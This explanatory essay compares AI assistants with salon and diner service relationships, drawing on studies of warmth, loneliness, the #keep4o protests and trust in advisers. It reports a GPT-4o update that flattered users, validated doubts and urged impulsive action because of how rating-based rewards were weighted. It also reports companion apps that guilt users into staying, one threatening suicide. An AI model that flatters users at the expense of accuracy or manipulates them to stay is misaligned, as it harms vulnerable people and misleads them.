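ChatGPT earns no wage, and users can't repay it with tips or favours. The company that runs it earns money from subscriptions, so it needs people to stay. Free users are also valuable to the company because they may subscribe later and their reactions help train later versions. A flat monthly fee gives the company less reason to want long conversations than one might expect, since every extra reply costs money to produce, though advertising would change that.

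In Cohen's salons, an owner-operator both provides the warmth and has a stake in the client's return. In a larger salon, the owner wants the client back, but a stylist on an hourly wage can be as distant as she likes within reason. With an AI assistant, the company has the stake and the product provides the warmth, but the company can set the product's manner directly, and the product can't hold back as an hourly employee can. Cohen's finding would therefore predict an assistant with the owner's friendliness and readiness to oblige, but without the owner's hurt at losing a client.

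Kirk and colleagues measured rising warmth in commercial models, which fits the first half of that prediction. It isn't strong evidence, since makers might also make their models warmer because users ask for it or because competitors have done so. A better test would compare companies that earn most of their revenue from consumer subscriptions with companies that earn most of it from business customers, who presumably care less whether the software is charming.

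### How training on ratings can reward warmth

An AI assistant can become ingratiating without its company deciding to make it so. In April 2025, OpenAI had to explain how this can happen after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

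OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, and trains it further on good replies written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals. These cover qualities such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring replies less likely. The relative weights of the signals determine how the final model behaves.

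The weights matter because the signals can disagree. Suppose a user asks about leaving a steady job to sell candles, and the model could give a frank reply or a flattering one. To use invented numbers, the main signal gives the frank reply 8 and the flattering one 6, while a signal built from user ratings gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the frank reply scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If the split is 60 to 40, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8, and training will push the model towards it. Over many prompts the model learns to flatter, even though nobody has changed their mind about what a good answer is.

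OpenAI believes its April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic because several changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and it also changed memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs data may deserve less of the blame than it usually gets. OpenAI also saw some cases in which the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

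OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the sycophantic update. Its standard tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone, and no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

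OpenAI's account concerns flattery and agreement, which are different from warmth. A stylist can be very warm while telling a client that a fringe would be a mistake. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a reason to extend the account to warmth, since the warm versions were more engaging but no more helpful. If ratings partly reflect how much people enjoyed a conversation, training on them will favour the warm version even when the help is identical.

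Salon clients also reward flattery. A stylist who tells every client that any haircut suits them probably gets good tips for a while. But the client lives with the haircut for six weeks and hears what other people think of it before deciding whether to come back, while a user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed this kind of short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

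That should help, since in the trial the extra appeal of the warm versions shrank by more than half in four weeks. But a lot depends on how a company measures the long term. If it treats everyone who keeps coming back as a success, it will include people like the participants who missed the AI more each week while liking it less.

### A listener that doesn't get tired

A service provider's patience has limits. Ruthie listened for an hour, but she had other tables to serve, and on another day she might have said so. A stylist who tires of hearing about a client's marriage can change the subject, refuse a late appointment, take offence, or suggest another salon. An AI assistant will decline some requests, but only because its makers trained it to, and it will discuss the marriage again the next day just as patiently.

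The ChatGPT users in *Digital Companionship* liked being able to bring up things that would wear out a friend, and some discussed difficulties at work that they did not want colleagues to see. Of the 15 Replika users, 14 could name something their companion reliably provided and people didn't. One, a 40-year-old woman whose disability keeps her mostly at home, found it steady in a way she had struggled to find in human relationships. Another participant regretted a conversation enough to erase it from the chatbot's memory, an option that a hairdresser's client doesn't have.

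Users can also find relief in not being a burden. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul, describes a participant whose mother had died by suicide. She could take her grief to the AI again and again, which the people around her could not have kept up with. Another participant preferred the AI to her friends because it was quicker and more convenient. The study's first author, who kept a diary of her own use, contrasted the AI's acceptance with a stranger in one of the platform's voice chats who asked whether she was a pig. According to the study, this kind of care makes it easier to start a conversation and raises the standard that human friends have to meet. An AI boyfriend is a companion product, but an AI assistant is available in much the same way.

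Some of what users lose is information. When a stylist looks bored or says "well, what did you say to him first?", the client learns something about how her story sounds to another person. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), on romantic relationships with conversational AI, argues that conflict between two people comes from two independent wills, whereas an AI partner resists only in ways that the user has set up or allowed. With a general assistant, the maker controls more of this and the user less, but the resistance still doesn't come from someone who has lost patience.

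One of the American young adults in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) pointed out that people give an AI only a small snapshot of their situation, and that it can be biased in their favour. A hairdresser who has known a client for fifteen years also hears only the client's side, but she has heard much more of it and may remember that the client blamed someone else last year. Participants' accounts also suggested that talking things through with a chatbot can leave other people, including clinicians, out of a decision. One participant had stopped taking a prescribed medicine because she felt it wasn't working and it was spoiling her appetite.

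The other loss is the chance to give. The widowers who set up the diner in the mornings were useful to people they liked, and they may have got as much out of that as out of the coffee. Users can thank an assistant, and many people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues stayed to say goodbye to theirs for no extra pay. But there is no good reason to think the assistant benefits, so a user who wants to be needed will have to look elsewhere.

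Some companion apps imitate need. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) covers AI companions that resist when users try to leave, and gives the example of one that threatens suicide. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that these relationships have no natural endpoint and that Replika users have reported guilt and shame at abandoning a companion, sometimes after it said it was hurt. Cohen's owners were hurt when clients left because they had lost a friend and part of their income. When an app displays the same hurt, the only known loss is the company's, and the user's guilt helps the company keep a subscription. Assistants mostly don't do this, though *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* also criticises the milder habit of ending every reply with another question, which assistant users will recognise.

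### Fifteen minutes against loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on whether a listener that can't be hurt or tired can still make people less lonely. In one, in April 2023, people spent 15 minutes chatting by text with an AI or with another participant, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. A further group chatted with an AI they believed was a person. In a second experiment, in May 2024, 1,381 people spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots that ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-4, under different instructions. The three were a caring companion named Jessie; a general assistant told to be formal, brief and unemotional; and a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar.

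The table gives average loneliness before and after, on a 100-point scale.

| Fifteen minutes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *April 2023* | | |
| Another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| An AI | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| An AI that people took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 (could be chance) |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| *May 2024* | | |
| The caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 |
| The formal assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 |
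| The arithmetic and grammar bot | 36.6 | 37.1 (could be chance) |

The AI did about as well as a human, but the human was a stranger from the same website who was also paid $3. Nobody compared the AI with a friend or a hairdresser. The 2023 groups had only 32 to 58 people each, so a moderate difference between the AI and the human could easily have gone undetected. The drop comes from the 37% who took the AI for a person, and they may have been the ones getting on best with it.

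The second experiment gives more evidence about why the conversations helped. Participants rated how far the chatbot made them feel heard, meaning that it seemed to understand them and take them seriously. The companion scored 70.6 out of 100 and the formal assistant 24.9. Participants also rated the companion's general performance higher, at 82.3 to 68.9, although both ran on the same model. De Freitas and colleagues found that both ratings helped explain the fall in loneliness, and that feeling heard explained more of it.

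The 2.1-point improvement doesn't show what ChatGPT does for lonely people, because the assistant in the experiment was told to avoid emotional responses and commercial assistants are much friendlier. Their effect probably falls somewhere between the two. But people rarely seem to have thought of ChatGPT as a remedy for loneliness in early 2024, when De Freitas and colleagues collected app-store reviews. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Those reviews predate GPT-4o, and most people who get some comfort from a tool wouldn't mention it in a review.

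In a week-long experiment, the relief from loneliness seems to have worn off by the next day. Participants talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, and their loneliness fell during the sessions on all seven days, by an average of 5.9 points (from 36.6 to 30.7). But loneliness also fell gradually over the week in a control group who only filled in a daily questionnaire, at least as fast as in the companion group, so the relief does not seem to have accumulated. The version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes "momentary reductions".

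Temporary relief still has some value, and the diner may not have offered much more. Rosenbaum cites older research on bereavement in which people found comfort in each other's company during the day but felt lonely again at night in an empty house, where an assistant would still be available.

### Helping the lonely or living off them

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, take a much darker view of this relief. A company that sells companionship earns more the longer its customers stay lonely, so it can profit from prolonging their loneliness. They call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. On their account, companion apps draw people in with constant affirmation. Only the user can get hurt, and the company can change the companion whenever it likes. Over time the easy relationship replaces difficult ones, and the user loses practice at dealing with people. They also point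 to Replika advertisements aimed at lonely men and at people with childhood trauma.

Muldoon and Parke exclude general-purpose models from their argument because the financial incentives behind them are markedly different. That seems right about companies' intentions. OpenAI doesn't need its users to be lonely, and a company that did would have had little reason to withdraw a flattering model within days. But the GPT-4o episode also shows that a company can end up with a product that tells vulnerable people what they want to hear simply by training on what users liked. Their argument about motive doesn't apply very well to assistants, though the argument about substitution might, because it depends on what users do with the product rather than why anyone built it.

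Kappy's also earned money from lonely people. More than half its business came from regulars, and its owner knew that widowhood brought customers in. Few people would call this exploitation, probably because the diner put lonely people in a room with other people. George built a special booth for a group of older men who had grown up with neighbourhood clubs in the city and no longer knew who lived next door. Their friendships could have survived the diner's closing. A private conversation with an AI assistant doesn't introduce the user to anyone, although the assistant could suggest joining a bowling league.

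So it matters a good deal whether people who confide in an AI end up seeing more or less of other people. The longer studies are mostly about companion apps, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several of them. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion did better on emotional and general wellbeing than students who didn't use it, while a 21-day trial with 183 people found no overall effect on loneliness. Kirk and colleagues had people talk with a general model for a month and also found no detectable effect on loneliness.

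*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing, as Muldoon and Parke would expect. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had given up chatbots by then. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, and the results held among people still using chatbots. But the study was observational, and the same pattern would appear if someone turned to the app because their friends had moved away and they felt low.

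## Loyalty to the person or to the firm

When a popular stylist leaves a salon, some clients book with someone else there and others ask the stylist where she is going. Their choices give the owner a better idea of whether clients are loyal to the salon or to the stylist. Companies that run AI assistants get a similar test of their users' loyalty each time they replace one model with another.

### Why clients stay with someone they like

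Price and Arnould found that clients who are friends with their hairdresser are usually satisfied. Satisfied clients have little reason to look for another hairdresser, and the friendship also gives them some company during the appointment. *Relational Benefits in Services Industries* (Gwinner, Gremler and Bitner, 1998) found that regular customers valued this social side of a service, but cared more about being confident of what they would get.

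Clients may also stay because leaving is difficult. *Consumer Switching Costs* (Burnham, Frels and Mahajan, 2003) divides the costs of switching into effort, money and lost relationships. A client who changes stylists has to explain her hair all over again, may lose a discount, and gives up someone she likes. She may also feel embarrassed walking past the old salon with a new haircut. These costs can keep a client whose haircuts have been getting worse for a year, so the owner can't tell from a full appointment book whether her clients are happy or just embarrassed to leave.

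Friendship with a stylist seems to go with loyalty to that stylist in particular. *Personal-loyalty and pricing benefits from hairstylist-client commercial friendship* (Pamacheche and Duh, 2021) surveyed 562 people in Johannesburg who had kept the same hairstylist for ten months. Commercial friendship accounted for nearly half the variation in how loyal clients felt to the stylist, in whether they intended to stay, and in how loyally they behaved. Only loyal behavior made clients more willing to pay a higher price. The survey left out clients who had left before ten months, and people who are generally pleased with their stylist tend to give high marks to everything, so the true link is probably weaker than these figures suggest.

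Embarrassment should play little part in keeping people with an AI assistant, because users who switch won't run into the old one in the street. The effort of starting again and the loss of an assistant they have grown fond of could both matter a great deal.

### Whose client she is

Yim, Tse and Chan (2008), in *Strengthening Customer Loyalty Through Intimacy and Passion*, studied how customers' affection for staff affects the firm. They surveyed customers of fast-food restaurants, where people deal with whoever is at the counter, and of hair salons, where they often see the same stylist for years. Two of their measures, intimacy (a feeling of closeness) and passion (something more like excitement), came from a psychological theory of love. Customers who felt this kind of affection for a firm were more loyal to it than their satisfaction and trust would explain. Affection for the staff also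 tended to pass to the firm, but when the tie to an employee was very close, the customer could end up loyal to the employee at the firm's expense.

Marketing researchers use the term employee-owned loyalty for loyalty that a firm can lose when an employee leaves. Palmatier, Scheer and Steenkamp (2007), in *Customer Loyalty to Whom?*, examined it among business buyers and the salespeople who served them. Buyers who were loyal to a salesperson benefited the seller financially, but the seller risked losing part of their business if the salesperson moved to a competitor. That risk gives the salesperson leverage to ask for a raise. A stylist with forty loyal clients has the same leverage over the salon owner, which may be one reason owners like clients to know more than one member of staff.

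If an AI assistant works like a salon, the model corresponds to the stylist and the company to the owner. A regular user should become attached to the particular model, or to a persona she has built on it, and replacing it should feel like losing a person. The replacement's abilities shouldn't help much, just as a new hairdresser's skill doesn't console a client who misses the old one. Users' fondness for the model should extend to the company while the model stays, but they are likely to blame the company when the model is replaced.

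Users' relationships with an AI assistant could plausibly resemble most people's dealings with a bank, which are only pseudo-relationships in Gutek's sense. When a bank replaces its staff or redesigns its app, customers complain briefly and carry on. Users might do the same when an assistant changes, in which case they are loyal to the firm, or perhaps just acting out of habit.

### Two farewells to GPT-4o

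OpenAI unintentionally tested the prediction when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. Most users lost access to it at once when GPT-5 became the default on 7 August 2025.

Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. That September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it might switch models mid-conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. For an attached user, this was a bit like telling a stylist about a bereavement and being passed to a colleague.

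On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and this time it went through with it, on 13 February. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 量子位 (QbitAI), the company's reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Two weeks later, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model in ChatGPT.

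The best evidence that attachment to a particular model is uncommon is that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o. If such attachment were common, many more people would presumably have kept choosing it. Campaigners replied that the figure was unfair because free users couldn't select GPT-4o, and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand. Both objections are reasonable. The share among paying users, who had the choice, must have been higher than 0.1%, though OpenAI hasn't said how much higher. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users by then, so even 0.1% could be a few hundred thousand people, many times the number who signed the petition.

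On either reading, the great majority of ChatGPT's users moved to the new model without much fuss, behaving like bank customers. The prediction from the salon can apply only to a minority, and most of the evidence about them comes from their online posts.

### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two coders marked the themes in each post. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Most posts (59%) matched none of the themes, which is normal for a hashtag full of slogans.

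The posts about the bond read a lot like the prediction. One user had called her assistant Rui, and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." She still had the name, the app and the account, but for her the person was gone. Another wrote that using a new model was "seriously like meeting a new person". A third was sorry not to have said goodbye to Hugh, an AI friend. One post also fits the claim that a better replacement wouldn't help. Its writer didn't care whether GPT-5 was smarter and added that "a lot of smart people are assholes".

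Of the 192 posts about practical reliance, 93 (48%) also expressed a bond, compared with 24% of the remaining posts. One person who ran a creative business called GPT-4o a partner whose creativity had often helped, and described losing it without notice as a huge blow to the business. The salon account would predict this overlap, since there too affection grows out of useful service. Some of the overlap is probably due to post length, though, because long posts have more room for both themes than short ones like "WE NEED GPT-4O BACK".

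Lai also looked at why private sadness became a public campaign. About half of the posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed" made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Expressions of grief were no more common in the first group than in the second. The first group had only 31 posts, so the exact figure could easily differ in another sample, but the pattern suggests that anger at having no choice was partly separate from grief. People dislike having any product changed without their consent, so some of the August protest would have happened even if users had felt no attachment to the assistant.

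Wu collected far more material, 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, and used an AI model to label them. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for wanting GPT-4o kept or for opposing changes to it, and each could be labelled with up to two reasons. Trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship was the most common reason, but it appeared in only 37% of these posts. The model's way of talking appeared in 31%, users' rights in 29% and the lack of any equivalent in 28%.

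Attachment also seems to vary with the language of a post. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, and found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | Posts | Period | Share expressing a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito, Japanese | 74 | 8–9 August 2025 | 78% |
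| Naito, English | 76 | 8–9 August 2025 | 38% |
| Lai, English | 1,482 | 6–14 August 2025 | 27% |
| Wu, many languages | 57,419 | August 2025–March 2026 | 15% (as a reason to keep the model) |

Figures that range from 15% to 78% can't all be estimates of the same thing. The studies defined a bond differently, and Wu counted one only when a user gave it as a reason. Naito attributes the gap between languages to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to think of themselves in terms of their relationships, while English speakers are quicker to protest or make jokes. That may be right, but the method probably widened the gap. Ambiguous posts were put in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, and emotionally ambiguous posts were more common in Japanese. English posts also included many memes and in-jokes, which went into a miscellaneous category.

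The main weakness of all three studies is that people who didn't mind losing GPT-4o had no reason to post about it, least of all under a hashtag demanding its return. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which is about four and ten posts per account, so a few very upset people could have written much of the total. Posts are also public performances, as Lai points out, and a post about losing a friend gets more attention than one about a disrupted workflow. Wu's labels came from GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model people were mourning, and Wu has so far checked only the reason labels against a human reader, on 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement. These studies show that some users experienced the change as a bereavement, and what that was like, but not how many did.

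### Whether the new model was colder

Some of the protesters may have been right that the new model was worse. A client who complains that the new stylist is cold may be missing the old one, or the new one may really be cold. The salon prediction is interesting only if people grieve even when the replacement is as good.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tried to separate the two. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager wanting an AI friend, and ran each five times with GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models. An automated tool scored every reply from 1 to 10. Average empathy scores did not meaningfully differ, at 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. The newer models were better at noticing that someone was in danger. In a conversation about self-harm with a minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6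 for this during the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The newer models were also somewhat more likely to give advice that counted as unsafe under the scoring rules.

If that is right, users lost something they called empathy, but it doesn't show up as empathy when measured. This is roughly what one would expect if they were attached to GPT-4o in particular, because its manner was familiar and the new model's, though equally sympathetic, was not.

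The test has some problems, though. The models answered prepared messages under an instruction to be warm and supportive, so a model that is cold without that instruction could have scored well. Nearly every score was close to 9, leaving little room for differences to appear. The judge was an AI model scoring what a clinician would want, while users were probably talking about jokes, rhythm and willingness to play along. The comparison used GPT-5-mini, the smallest of its generation, and probably a different GPT-4o from the one people knew. Wu notes that OpenAI never issued a permanent dated copy of the later version used in ChatGPT. So the result makes it less likely that GPT-5 was plainly worse at comforting people, but users may still have noticed a real difference.

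Later replacements suggest that attachment doesn't depend on anything unique to GPT-4o. In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, a later model of the GPT-5 generation. Its fans considered its successor, GPT-6.2, inferior, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026). OpenAI's critics had said much the same about GPT-5. Each model seems to gather its own regulars, as each new stylist does. But people may also complain about every change, and a news story about angry users doesn't show which explanation accounts for more of the reaction.

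Users can become attached to an assistant's voice as well as its model. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* covers users who were furious that OpenAI was retiring their favourite ChatGPT voices. A company can replace the voice and the model separately, and either change could upset users. A salon can't easily separate a stylist's voice, memory and skill, so clients lose all three at once when the stylist leaves.

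### When the companion stays but changes

Replika, the companion app, is a useful comparison because nobody disputes why its users were attached. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, surveyed 101 users and found that they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users rated how much they would mourn the permanent loss of various things, giving their Replika 64 out of 100, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47.

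The same people expected to be about as *disappointed* at losing a favourite app as at losing their Replika, with both at 75. People are disappointed to lose any product they like, but mourning seems to require something closer to a relationship. No comparable survey exists for GPT-4o, though one would be a good way to find out how much of the anger over a retired model is grief and how much is annoyance. Replika's users had signed up for a companion, and the researchers recruited them from fan forums, so these scores are probably near the upper limit for any assistant.

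In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly out of concern for minors. The company responded by removing erotic role play for everyone. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject." De Freitas and colleagues counted posts in Replika's Reddit communities before and after the removal. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60, and the negative share of all posts grew by about 11 percentage points. Nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update that added a feature.

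Sadness was the most common emotion after the change, but it was not reliably more common than fear, surprise or anger. Some people grieved and some wanted refunds, and the two groups surely overlapped. About seven weeks later, the company let users who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

Replika's users had a different experience from GPT-4o's. Rui's owner lost Rui, whereas Replika's users still had a companion with the same name and face, but it no longer acted as if it wanted them. In a salon, losing Rui would be like having a stylist leave, while the change in Replika would be like having the stylist come back from a talk with the manager and discuss only hair. De Freitas and colleagues compare the change to a sudden rejection by a partner, and some users described it that way themselves.

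### Following the stylist

A client whose stylist moves to a salon across town can follow the stylist there. Unless the stylist's contract prevents this, the owner can do little to stop it. The option to leave gives the client some power even if she never uses it, because an owner who knows that clients might follow a stylist will be more reluctant to treat that stylist badly.

GPT-4o's users couldn't follow it to another company because it is a closed model, which means that OpenAI keeps its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves) on its own servers. In the terms used by Palmatier and co-workers, users' loyalty may belong to the model, but OpenAI owns the model, which can't resign, ask for a raise or take customers to a competitor as an employee could. OpenAI therefore ran almost none of the usual risk of employee-owned loyalty. At most, attached users could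 leave for another company's model, which they didn't want either.

As a partial exception, software developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so a determined user could find it in some other app. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from that interface, and the most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article for website owners, gives 14 January 2027 as the date when GPT-4o leaves the interface altogether.

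Some campaigners realised that they needed a model they could take elsewhere. In February 2026 they asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights for non-commercial research, and in July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked for an open licence. If OpenAI had agreed, other companies could have offered the model, as they do with Meta's Llama. The February petition had only 472 signatures by October, against nearly 24,000 for the one asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Most people evidently wanted the model back in ChatGPT and had little interest in the right to use it elsewhere. By the summer, according to 量子位, the campaigners' fallback request was only for a promise not to delete the model, and OpenAI hadn't responded.

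An open release would also have had drawbacks. OpenAI could no longer have corrected or withdrawn the model, which had once needed an emergency rollback for flattery and did badly in the self-harm conversation above.

Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice to explain why the campaign was so loud. Dissatisfied customers can leave or complain, and they are more likely to complain when leaving is hard. Users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in 2023, sometimes tried to recreate their companion on another service because they believed it could move. Most people who mourned GPT-4o thought their companion was inseparable from OpenAI's model and couldn't be moved, so they put their energy into getting OpenAI to reverse its decision.

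The posts in Wu's collection fit this account, since only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. But people who had moved to Claude or Gemini would have stopped posting under #keep4o, so the posts would show little migration even if many people had switched.

Users' complaints worked in August 2025 but not in February 2026. In August, OpenAI had just taken a popular model away from nearly everyone, including paying users, and couldn't be sure how many would cancel. By February, most users had spent six months with newer models. The remaining enthusiasts were more upset than ever, judging by the number of posts, which peaked around the retirement, but they were too few to matter commercially. A salon would probably have hesitated longer, since losing even a few regulars leaves visible gaps in its appointment book.

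### What memory adds to the cost of leaving

When a stylist leaves a salon, most of what she knows about her clients goes with her, though many salons keep a card with each client's colour formula and allergies. An AI assistant is like a salon that writes everything on the card. Saved conversations and stored memories belong to the user's account, so they remain when one model replaces another. The new model can use details such as a user's divorce, dog or half-finished novel from the first day.

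This probably softens the loss for practical work, but it is less likely to help an attached user. De Freitas and colleagues cite psychological research on when people feel that someone is no longer the same person, including studies of the families of patients with neurodegenerative disease. Changes in moral character and personality produce that feeling more than memory loss does. For assistants, this implies that a new model with the old model's notes will still seem like somebody else, and possibly slightly creepy, as in the student's remark about the dead friend's skin.

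Personal history was also the least common of the specific reasons in Wu's posts. Only 11% of posts that gave a reason mentioned tailored help, memory or a shared past, and 63% of those also mentioned trust or the relationship. This low share doesn't mean that history is unimportant to people, because most of these users still had their old conversations and were complaining about losing GPT-4o's manner. Chen and colleagues' interviewees, some of whom did lose their shared history, often described the loss as something like grief.

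Conversation history matters more when a user thinks about moving to another company, because the new company doesn't have it. She can download old conversations or paste a summary of herself into a rival product, much as a client tells a new stylist how she usually has her hair cut, but this only works up to a point. Wu cites research on online platforms which found that people who can't take their data with them are easier to keep and have less bargaining power when the price or the service changes. By that reasoning, someone with three years of stored conversations has more to lose by leaving than someone who started last week, even if both feel the same about the model.

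So memory should tie users to the company more than to any one model. A maker that keeps replacing its models has good reason to build it, just as a salon owner has good reason to keep client records. The resulting loyalty could look like affection in the company's figures, even though some users would be staying because they like the assistant and others, like the client with the year of bad haircuts, because starting again elsewhere is too much trouble.

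The Keep4o studies can't separate these groups because they analysed posts and didn't track anyone who left. A company could do it fairly easily by comparing cancellation rates among users with and without long stored histories in the months after it retires a favourite model. If the salon research is right about affection and the platform research is right about data, users with long histories should be the most upset and the least likely to leave.

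## Trust and the quality of advice

Salon clients can quickly tell whether a haircut is good, but advice is harder to judge, because the client usually knows less than the adviser and a mistake can take years to show or can look like bad luck. A client who likes her adviser may also check the advice less, which would leave the adviser freer to recommend whatever earns him the most. Finance is a good place to study this in human advisers, because researchers can compare their recommendations with what the evidence favours and add up the fees.

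### What a trusted money manager can charge

Professionally managed funds in the United States have on average trailed the market by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after fees. Some estimates that include payments to brokers and advisers put investors' losses as high as 2% a year. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) argue that people still hire these professionals because they trust them. They think many investors are too nervous to take risks alone and hire someone who makes the risk bearable, much as patients prefer a doctor they know even for routine treatment. Two of the three knew the industry from the inside, since Shleifer had co-founded a money-management firm and Vishny still owned part of it.

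In their model, trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and "schmoozing", not from past results. A regular's trust in a hairdresser has many of the same sources, but it also depends on the hairdresser's earlier haircuts.

An investor in the model splits her savings between a safe asset, such as a bank account, and a risky one that she expects to earn R more per year. Risk worries her, and how much depends on who manages the money. Suppose she trusts Anna more than Ben, so that the same risk causes her 1/t times as much worry with Ben, where t is less than 1. After subtracting the fee and the worry, her benefit from investing is proportional to (R − Anna's fee)² with Anna and to t × (R − Ben's fee)² with Ben.

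She stays with Anna until those two amounts are equal. If Ben charges nothing, they are equal when Anna's fee is R(1 − √t). With R at 5% and t at 0.81, √t is 0.9, so Anna can charge up to 0.5%. If Ben charges 1%, Anna can charge up to 1.4%, so her advantage shrinks to 0.4 percentage points.

Suppose a client has £100,000 and would put half of it into shares if Anna worked for nothing. With Ben, also working for nothing, she would put in £40,500 and expect to make £2,025 a year more than the bank would pay. With Anna charging 0.5%, she would put in £45,000 and expect to make £2,250 more, less a £225 fee, which also leaves £2,025. She expects the same gain as with Ben and has more of her savings at risk, but she feels equally comfortable.

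That is the most Anna could charge this client. In the full model, two managers compete, and each has clients who trust that manager more. Each charges θ/(1+θ) × R/2, where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unevenly clients trust the two. If θ is 0, clients trust both equally, and competition pushes fees down to cost, which the model sets at zero. The fee rises to a quarter of R when θ is 1, or 1.25 points if R is 5%. Clients' general level of anxiety doesn't affect the fee, so a manager profits only from being trusted more than the rival.

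Experiments give this some support. In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos had participants play a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. The researchers measured trustworthiness by the amount returned. Participants then acted as investors, and they took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy manager even when that manager cost more. UNSW BusinessThink's *Trust vs fees* describes a further version that used photographs of managers to prompt judgements of trust. Returning money in a game is a sign of fairness but very little evidence of investment skill, so people seem to pay for trust separately from performance. The experiment didn't test whether they also read the small print less carefully, though that seems a fair guess.

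In Gennaioli and colleagues' model, even expensive, generic advice leaves Anna's clients better off, because without a manager they would keep everything in the bank and miss out on the higher return. A warm assistant could also leave someone better off if it gets them to ask about a lump or a letter from the tax office that they would otherwise have ignored.

### Why the adviser agrees

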